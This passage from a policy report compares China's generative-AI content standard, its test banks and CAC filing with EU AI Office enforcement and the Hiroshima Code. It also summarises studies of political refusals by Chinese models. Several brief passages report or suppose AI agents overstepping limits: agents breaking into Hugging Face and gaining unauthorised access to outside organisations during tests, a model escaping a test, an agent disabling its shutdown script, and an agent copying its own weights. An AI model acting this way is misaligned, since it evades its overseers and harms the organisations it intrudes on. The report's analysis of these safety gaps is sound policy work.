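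For the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of these risks. Software examines at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% must pass. A large dataset can meet these standards and still contain a great deal of unwanted material. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, 2% of which is about 300 billion. Filtering to this standard makes forbidden content rarer, but a large model will probably still learn some of it.

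The standard lets developers use foreign data but requires them to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, without setting a ratio. Its term for "foreign" also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where much of the uncensored writing in Chinese comes from.

Developers then build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month:

- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The minimum numbers for the individual risks add up to only 1,130, so the developer chooses the subjects of the rest.
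- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse covers the 17 risks in the first two categories, with at least 20 questions on each.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. It also covers gender, age, occupation and health.

The last bank prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. The standard tells models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. A chatbot should therefore explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a leaflet calling for its overthrow. Many questions fall between these, such as why a government campaign in the 1950s led to a famine. The developer decides whether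 such a question goes in one bank, the other or neither.

### A worked test

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with the smallest samples that the standard allows. The results in this table are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are the standard's own:

| Test | Questions | Result | Rate | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 | 913 acceptable answers | 91.3% | At least 90% | Pass |
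| Content, judged by software | 1,000 | 904 acceptable answers | 90.4% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 287 refusals | 95.7% | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | 18 refusals | 6.0% | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails overall because it has to pass every part. It may refuse at most 15 (5%) of the 300 questions it should answer, and it refused 18. The developer has to make it less cautious while ensuring that it still refuses at least 285 (95%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. This is difficult because training a model to answer more questions about Chinese history may also make it answer some that the censors want it to refuse.

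Because the pass marks are averages over all subjects, a chatbot could in principle fail completely on one of the most sensitive subjects in China, such as separatism, and still pass both tests. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank were about separatism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a chatbot that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. If 20 of the 500 questions to refuse were about separatism, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a chatbot that answered all 12 but refused everything else would still have a refusal rate of 96%.

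A Chinese regulator seems very unlikely to accept that result. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that the CAC's provincial offices often ask for better scores than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites NetEase's advice to developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. The advice dates from the 2024 draft, but the final standard has the same minimums on these two points.

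The 90% pass mark for content, which may seem low for a government that cares so much about the subject, applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it. Providers must also screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. The filters can catch many of the bad answers the model still produces.

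The test has weaknesses even as a test of content. Bit Wise points out that it uses simple questions and answers and requires no red teaming, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question that a user rephrased as academic research. Developers test their own models, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that some could conceal non-compliant training data from regulators. CSET (2025) finds it unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the generative AI standards as they rush to develop new models.

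### Steering people and restricting subjects

Manipulation risk under the EU Code depends on how a model influences people, whatever the subject. Thousands of personalised conversations that covertly won voters over to the European Commission's side could pose this risk, even if every statement in them was legal, while an essay fiercely attacking the Commission would not.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also limits what a European safeguard may do, because it protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive information without interference by public authorities. If an EU government ordered a developer to block criticism of its ministers, the order would raise a fundamental rights problem. Under China's Interim Measures, a provider may have a duty to block such criticism.

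The Hiroshima Code lists threats to democratic values and human rights among its risks but includes no test for them. A company could reasonably report its model's withholding of information about a government's abuses as one of these threats, although the same behaviour could raise the model's score in the Chinese refusal test.

False answers are harder to classify than refusals. Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to one-party rule, and it described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Unlike a refusal, this answer doesn't show users that something is missing, and they may believe it. Designing such answers to mislead millions of people would come close to the EU Code's definition of manipulation. But models also invent facts when their training data contains little about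 a person, and Pan and Xu could not tell whether this answer was deliberate.

Every jurisdiction restricts content, as defenders of the Chinese rules can point out. EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial hatred, and requires online platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The Chinese list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, defamation, and violations of privacy and copyright, and developers that block such content in China are doing much the same as those that block it in the EU.

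The reply is much weaker for the three entries that protect the state. EU law doesn't prohibit peaceful criticism that harms a country's image or undermines social stability. European courts can also overturn a restriction that violates freedom of expression, whereas Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution's free speech clause. A Chinese company that thinks a content rule goes too far can lobby the CAC, but it can't expect a judge to remove the rule.

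### What Chinese models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on political refusals. (This is not the team of the same name that tested models for Shanghai AI Laboratory.) The study used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government. A model that was generally cautious about political requests should have treated all three alike.

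They sent the requests in English to ten models, including DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max from China. The table gives the share of requests that each group explicitly refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

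Kimi gave the researchers a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when they changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed to official channels. American models also gave more cautious answers about China, so some of the effect isn't specific to Chinese developers, but the difference was far larger in the Chinese models.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests that criticised it without organising anyone (41.7%). Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about complaints.

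The 41.7% refusal rate for mere criticism is compatible with the standard's 5% limit on unnecessary refusals, because the limit applies only to the questions in the developer's own bank. Those questions must cover China's political system and history, but they needn't include a request for help with a critical letter. The models could usually tell criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that completed the task correctly classified criticism as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time. One possible explanation for the refusals is that a company risks punishment for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing a lawful request.

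In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers evaded the request without openly refusing it, compared with about 2% in English. The difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was also much smaller in Chinese. Counting only open refusals therefore misses part of the control, especially in Chinese.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations with each model. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate in about 22% of cases, compared with 6–10%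 for the non-Chinese models whose accuracy Pan and Xu measured.

These models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparisons help explain why the Chinese models refused more often. The Chinese and foreign models were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The Chinese models also refused more often in English, so Chinese-language training data can't account for the whole difference. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

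Neither team claims to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. Training data, company caution and safety training all differ between countries, and researchers cannot randomly assign developers to countries. Still, one would expect more refusals from models whose developers must build a bank of political questions to refuse and update it every month. The CAC also enforces the rules. By its own account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

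*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which were developed outside China, also gave slanted answers, more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One likely reason is that censorship and state media have shaped the Chinese-language text that all developers train on. If so, China's control of content also affects foreign models that never had to pass its test.

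A downloaded Chinese model also includes any refusals that its developer trained into the weights. A foreign company that builds a customer service tool on a Chinese open-weight model may therefore pass on restrictions it doesn't know about. These can affect even travel questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu advice about visiting a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

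### Techniques that serve both purposes

Many of the tools that block a banned slogan can also block a request for help with a nerve agent. Developers can filter either subject out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and use classifiers to screen requests and answers. Providers can suspend people who repeatedly make banned requests. Chinese companies have to maintain these controls for political reasons, so they already have the staff and software to apply them to weapons. When a service runs on a user's phone, the standard requires a security module that checks output and keeps logs.

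Some tools for controlling political content work less well against weapons risks. A list of 10,000 keywords can catch the name of a banned organisation, but a dangerous question about a pathogen may contain only words found in any biology textbook. A reviewer with a political checklist could not reliably recognise it either. A company gains experience in running filters from the content test, but for weapons risks it also needs people who know which scientific details matter.

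None of the standard's 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A test question about building a bomb might come under terrorism or harm to health, but a developer could meet the minimum numbers of questions without including one. According to Bit Wise, the earlier TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no further details. The May 2024 draft dropped this passage, and the final list of risks doesn't restore it.

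A pass mark of 90% also suits some harms better than others. If one answer in ten is rude about a region's inhabitants, the provider can gradually reduce that rate, but the same failure rate on questions about pathogens would let an attacker get a working step towards one by repeating the question.

Refusals show little about what a model can do. A model can refuse every question about chemical weapons and still be able to answer them, which matters once someone downloads the weights and removes the refusals. The content test therefore can't replace the capability estimate that the EU Code and the Shanghai framework require. The test also covers only text, while an agent can do harm through its actions, so an agent that disables its own shutdown script while writing an acceptable report would pass.

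Conversely, a small model trained mostly on foreign newspapers might fail the Chinese test because it discusses Tibet and Taiwan too freely, yet be of no use to anyone trying to build a weapon.

TC260 could narrow the gap with fairly little effort by adding weapons and cyberattacks to the list of risks. Developers would then have to write questions about these risks, test their models and update the questions every month, as they already do for separatism. To cover loss of control, TC260 would need a different kind of test, in which the model has tools, a task and an opportunity to break the rules.

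## What the state sees and what it can stop

A Chinese developer can't open a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China has reviewed the company's documents, tried out the model and issued a filing number, even if the model has passed the developer's own content test. In the EU, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval, but the AI Office can later require the developer to change or withdraw it. The Hiroshima Code gives no one the power to block a model or force its withdrawal.

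### Filing a chatbot in China

China's filing duty for services that could shape public opinion covers all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The duty may also cover some products meant only for business customers.

The company usually begins with algorithm filing, an older and easier procedure that China introduced in March 2022 for recommendation software. Providers had to file within ten working days of launching a service, so officials learned about it afterwards. The Interim Measures of 2023 refer to the same procedure, but the authorities then added a second, much harder one for generative models. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

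Guangzhou's official guide to filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the harder procedure in six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or the documents as the office directs, and submits them again. If it passes, the case goes to the national CAC.
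6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

The documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its additional content controls and one without. The second lets officials see how the model behaves without a separate filter on its answers.

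No official document specifies what the officials test. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected political and other banned content to come first, and some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. A company may have to retrain its model several times before the CAC is satisfied. The lawyers disagreed on whether provincial offices run tests or only forward the paperwork, but according to the Guangdong guide, the office there runs tests.

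The guide sets no time limit. *CAC Filing System* (2026), by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, estimates three to six months. This is only one vendor's figure, but it is plausible for a procedure with two reviews and repeated submissions. That would be a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months.

A company whose application uses someone else's filed model through a programming interface can follow a lighter procedure called registration (登记). The company deals only with the local office and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, writing new instructions for the model may be compatible with registration, but changing its weights or substantially altering its safety layer is much more likely to require a full filing.

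The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Of those services, 133 completed filing in September and October 2026, more than two a day. Bit Wise puts the number of filings in August 2024 at 190, and China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) puts the total at the end of March 2025 at 346.

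The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again. Some companies may be stuck adjusting and retrying for a long time.

If a company launches a service without filing, officials can penalize it under the other laws that the Interim Measures rely on. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the company, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

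App stores also help enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without the necessary permits. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by the lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀, describes the case. Applications already on the market must now display the name of their model and its filing or registration number, which makes an unfiled service easier to spot.

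### What escapes filing

The procedure is for public services, so it misses several situations that matter for frontier risks.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore let its own staff use a new model, for example to write code or do AI research, without filing. It can also launch a model abroad while it waits for the CAC, as Bit Wise expected some companies to do.

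A developer that only publishes weights for download has no chatbot for the CAC to test, so the filing procedure doesn't give officials a clear way to hold the weights back. A company that later runs the model as a public service in China must file, but by then the weights may have been available worldwide for months. The government could still stop a release by other means, such as a direct instruction or export controls, but these don't require officials to test the model first.

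A less obvious gap is that a company may be able to register an agent without a safety assessment report if it builds the agent on a filed model and leaves that model unchanged. Suppose the filed model only answers questions, but the agent can also run programs, send messages and make payments. Much of the new danger comes from these tools, which the original filing may never have covered. The local office still gets a test account, so it may notice a problem, but nobody has to describe the risks in writing.

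### Releasing the same model in the EU

If the Guangzhou company also wants to sell access to the model in the EU, and the model is above the computation threshold, the company notifies the Commission. If it has signed the EU Code's safety and security chapter, it also sends the AI Office two documents.

The first is the company's framework, which sets out its risk tiers, its safeguards and who is responsible for them. The company must give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The second is a report on the particular model, which describes the model and its tests, explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators.

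The company must provide the model report by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith and sends a shorter interim report, it can take up to 15 more business days. The Office may therefore not see the full justification until three weeks after release. The report covers severe risks more thoroughly than any Chinese filing, but it may arrive too late to prevent a bad release.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the articles of the AI Act that gave the AI Office its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. An evaluation can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine.

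| Article | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so |
| 93 | Require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies, the limit is €15 million, which could be much more than 3% of their turnover.

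The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first tool, and formal powers as an option if the dialogues aren't enough. The AI Office had held such dialogues for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change this timetable. They postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, they also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

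A European company that builds a product on another company's model will mostly deal with its national authority rather than the AI Office. National authorities are less prepared. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about the single contact points they were supposed to set up by August 2025.

### The first months of European enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission didn't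 name them.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. They came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

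The Commission then became more explicit about its powers. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

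By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So the AI Office has used its power to demand information, but its powers to order changes and impose fines remain largely untested.

An investigation may first have to settle whether the AI Act applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and it generally exempts research and testing before that point. If an unreleased model caused an incident, the company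 can argue that the Act didn't yet cover it.

The Commission's best reply is that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. It could add that an agent under test may run on a model Europeans already use. Much therefore depends on which models were on the EU market at the time, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission wouldn't say which versions were available. If the companies win this argument, the EU will have the same gap as China, where a model that never leaves the laboratory doesn't need a filing.

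Staffing is another limit. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people can read documents from 30 companies, but they probably can't test each company's latest model in depth. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some outside help, including a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a secure tool for employees to report violations. The reporting tool may be more valuable than the panel, because an employee can tell the Office which document to ask for.

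### What each authority knows at launch

A company that follows the Hiroshima Code can release a model whenever it likes. The company answers the OECD's questions only once a year, so a new model may be on the market for months before any answer covers it.

| | China | EU | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Provincial and national officials review documents and test the service | The AI Office has the company's framework | Nothing specific to the model |
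| At release | The service has a filing number | The Office receives the model report, or an interim one | No requirement |
| After release | Officials can order corrections or suspend the service | The Office can demand information, evaluate, order measures and fine | The company updates its public answers each year |
| Model used only inside the company | No filing | Disputed | The company may describe it |
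| Weights published without a service | No clear duty to file | Full duties if the model has systemic risk | The company may describe it |

The EU's power to order a recall is much less effective once a model's weights are public. China's check before launch would suit such models better, but it applies to the service, not the weights. Neither the EU nor China requires every dangerous open model to pass an official test before its developer uploads it.

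### Who does the testing

Under all three documents, developers test their own models first. They know the models best and can test them long before anyone else, but they lose the most from a bad result.

The EU Code deals with this conflict by requiring signatories to use qualified outside evaluators as well. The two main exceptions are when a signatory's model is as safe as another that has already gone through the process, and when the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. But the company chooses and usually pays its evaluators, so the AI Office still needs to check their independence. Virkkunen's mention of outside evaluation in the autumn requests suggests that the office has begun to do so.

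Chinese officials test models during filing or have agencies test them. Other state-backed institutes write broader tests, but companies don't have to pass these before launch.

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has the most relevant benchmark, the AI Safety Benchmark. According to Concordia AI, version 2.0 covers the frontier risks that CAICT added in February 2026, safety in settings such as energy, finance and transport, and the safety of agents and the platforms that run them. On paper, the frontier tests come close to the EU Code's specified risks. But in 2025 CAICT published results on only two subjects, invented facts and the security of coding models, although its 2024 plan was broader. Concordia AI finds it unclear when CAICT will systematically test for the new frontier risks and publish the results.

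A second institute under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is working on a different benchmark. On 13 July 2026, it invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due the next day. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will test models with large numbers of unusual inputs and attempts to get around their safeguards, and people will help to check for invented facts and leaked data.

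This benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national content standard. The institute has therefore probably adopted the standard's list, which leaves out frontier risks. If so, the industry ministry is backing two sets of tests, only one of which covers those risks.

The testers also have a say in future standards. The vice-chairs of TC260's AI safety working group come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency response centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and CAICT. This gives CAICT a way to get its frontier tests into a national standard, and from there into the filing process.

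### Could filing become a frontier safety check?

The argument for this is that China already has the hardest part, the power to delay a release. Officials can test a model before the public uses it, with its extra filters off, and withhold the filing number until the company fixes what they object to. The CAC wouldn't need a new law or agency to check whether a model helps with biological weapons. It has also extended filing to new kinds of service. The September and October filings included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

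Scholars have disagreed on how much control the CAC has. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had seen many firms merely register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators didn't accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model, which made filing more like licensing. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since a company doesn't get a filing number until two levels of government have reviewed its model.

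But licensing chatbots only partly protects against frontier risks. Officials who talk to a model through a test account mostly learn what it refuses, as in the content test. Finding out what it could do for a determined attacker takes specialists weeks, and the CAC handles more than two filings a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. That change would help frontier safety, because only a few developers make models that need specialist testing.

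Better tests wouldn't close the gaps in coverage either. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, so a check before public launch would have come too late. Filing gives China a power it could use for frontier safety, but the process isn't ready for that yet.

A sceptic might doubt that these officials should do the job. The industry ministry is supposed to help Chinese AI companies grow, and the CAC is supposed to control political content. Neither task gives an official much reason to delay a popular model that gives out dangerous information about chemistry but avoids forbidden political topics. Some evidence supports this worry. CAICT publishes its results without naming the systems, and the ministry's other institute is inviting companies to help write the test. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

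China isn't the only place with mixed duties, though. The Commission also promotes European AI, and the AI Office's new lead scientific adviser is to support innovation and adoption as well as testing. Companies can also improve a benchmark by helping with it, since they know how their models fail. Political control has one advantage for safety, because an agency that routinely tells large companies to retrain their models is less likely to give way when one complains about a delay.

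The objection is strongest on attention and openness. A CAC official has no reason to want a chatbot to explain nerve agents, but also has little reason to look for such answers while superiors judge the work by political content. If officials approve a dangerous model that the government wants to succeed, nobody outside will know, because the CAC doesn't publish its tests. European model reports are mostly secret too, but outside evaluators see part of the evidence, and employees and business customers can complain to the AI Office. Publishing the frontier results for named models would do more to answer the sceptic than moving the work to another ministry.

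### A comprehensive Chinese AI law

China has no general AI law like the EU's, and Concordia AI wrote in spring 2026 that it was unclear whether or when one would come. The government has said only that it is speeding up research into broader legislation. Meanwhile, legal scholars have been writing drafts.

Two groups lead this work. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed an AI Model Law and updated it several times. Their outline of version 4.0 called for developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent "extreme safety risks", including catastrophes that might follow from loss of control or failures that spread between systems. It called for the same duties to apply to agents. The other group, around China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in 2024. In 2026 it argued for technical standards on frontier safety, warning and emergency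 procedures, and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks.

The groups increasingly share members and ideas, so any law the government might pass is more likely to mention extreme risks. Expert drafts were still appearing in October 2026, when Concordia AI listed them among the subjects of a briefing. But the drafts are not binding, and the legislature could drop the passages on extreme risk or leave out any means of enforcing them.

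Besides changing the penalties, the Academy's outline would place duties on the developer throughout the model's life, whereas filing applies when a company offers a service. Such a law could cover models that a laboratory uses only internally and models whose weights it plans to publish. It would still have to specify which authority may inspect these models and whether that authority can stop their release.

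## Prospects for making the rules work together

A Chinese developer that sells in the EU has to produce two sets of evidence, because the CAC and the AI Office ask different questions about the same model. Interoperable rules would reduce this work by letting the developer use evidence prepared for one regulator, such as a test report, to satisfy the other.

Interoperability comes in three degrees. Two sides share a vocabulary if they mean the same thing by terms such as "loss of control". They share test methods if their laboratories can run the same test in the same way and compare the scores. They recognise each other's results if a regulator accepts a foreign test report without repeating the test. Recognition is the hardest because it requires the other two, as well as trust in whoever ran the test.

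| Degree | China and the EU | China and the Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Close on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Close on weapons and cyberattacks, less so on loss of control |
| Shared test methods | Some public tests in common among researchers, none among regulators | None, since the Hiroshima Code prescribes no tests |
| Recognition of results | No agreement, but the AI Office can read Chinese results as evidence | Nothing to recognise, since the OECD doesn't verify companies' answers |

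The two sides have made the most progress on vocabulary. The main remaining difficulty is words that look equivalent but cover more in Chinese, such as anquan and alignment. Different words for the same thing cause less trouble. For example, when the United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, the White House called its subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called it "AI". The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical.

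Researchers already share some test methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the public CyBench exercises and tested five American models, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Regulators have less in common, since the Chinese filing test measures whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, while developers assess what the model can do under the EU Code.

There is almost no mutual recognition of test results among the three frameworks. The EU has agreements with Japan, the United States and several other countries under which each side accepts some of the other's product tests, but it has none with China. Article 39 of the AI Act would let foreign bodies certify high-risk AI systems if their country had such an agreement. The Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models.

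### A filed Chinese model in the EU

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has filed a chatbot with the CAC. Training the model behind it took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company now wants to sell access to European businesses, and it signs all three chapters of the EU Code.

The company first has to check China's export rules. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, websites or apps. The company could therefore serve Europe from computers in China without a licence.

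Many European customers would prefer a model that runs in Europe. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek on privacy grounds in January 2025. European privacy law therefore encourages DeepSeek to use a data centre in Europe, which is the kind of deployment the Chinese draft covers. The ministry proposed simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, so the draft may add paperwork rather than ban such deployments. The consultation closed on 15 November.

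The company can then compare what the EU asks for with what it prepared for the CAC:

| EU requirement | What the company already has | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Records of data sources, filtering and labelling | Translate them and add details such as the model's design and energy use |
| Copyright policy | Copyright checks on training data | Adapt them to EU law and set up a contact for complaints |
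| Public summary of training content | The same data records | Rearrange them to fit the Commission's template |
| Risk tiers and acceptance criteria | Nothing | Write them |
| Tests for the four specified risks | A content test that measures refusals | Run capability tests |
| Outside evaluation | Officials' tests, which the CAC doesn't publish | Find qualified evaluators |
| Protection of the weights | General cybersecurity measures | Choose which attackers to guard against, and test the protection |
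| Serious incident reports | Monitoring staff and logs | Learn new triggers and deadlines |
| Representative in the EU | Nothing | Appoint one |

The data records are the most useful part of the Chinese file. The company had to check each source before collecting from it, so it knows where its data came from, which many developers find hard to reconstruct later. The rules on copying also overlap, since TC260's technical document of February 2024 told developers not to collect web pages whose owners had blocked automated collection, and signatories of the EU Code make a similar commitment.

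The content test results are much less useful because they mostly measure refusals, but the answers on discrimination and privacy could support the company's analysis of risks to fundamental rights. The company can also reuse the software that puts thousands of questions to the model, though specialists must write new questions.

A company that had gone beyond its legal duties would have less to do. A report like Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, but on the Guangzhou model, would address most of the EU's four specified risks, though not radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU Code sets requirements for outside evaluators' expertise but not their nationality, so a Chinese evaluator isn't excluded. The AI Office would probably want more than tests through a programming interface, though, because under the Code evaluators should have access to versions of the model with few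 safeguards.

Similar incident-reporting duties can still require separate work. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a larger incident. Under the EU Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. A team that can meet the Chinese deadline can also meet the European ones, but it has to watch for different events, because an agent copying its own weights to another server might not count as a network incident in China.

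The filing number, the list of blocked keywords and the bank of political questions have no counterpart under the EU Code. The political refusals could even cause difficulty, because the company's analysis of fundamental rights might have to cover the effects of millions of Europeans using a chatbot that evades questions about Chinese politics. The company can switch off the keyword filter for European customers, but refusals trained into the weights remain. If it retrains the model to remove them, test results for the Chinese version no longer fully apply to the European one.

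Another difficulty may arise when the AI Office asks for records. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Lawyers could argue about whether the AI Office is such a body, but a cautious company would seek Beijing's approval first. If Beijing refused, the company would have to choose between a European fine and a Chinese one. It could lower this risk by keeping copies of its test records in the EU from the start, if the export rules allow it.

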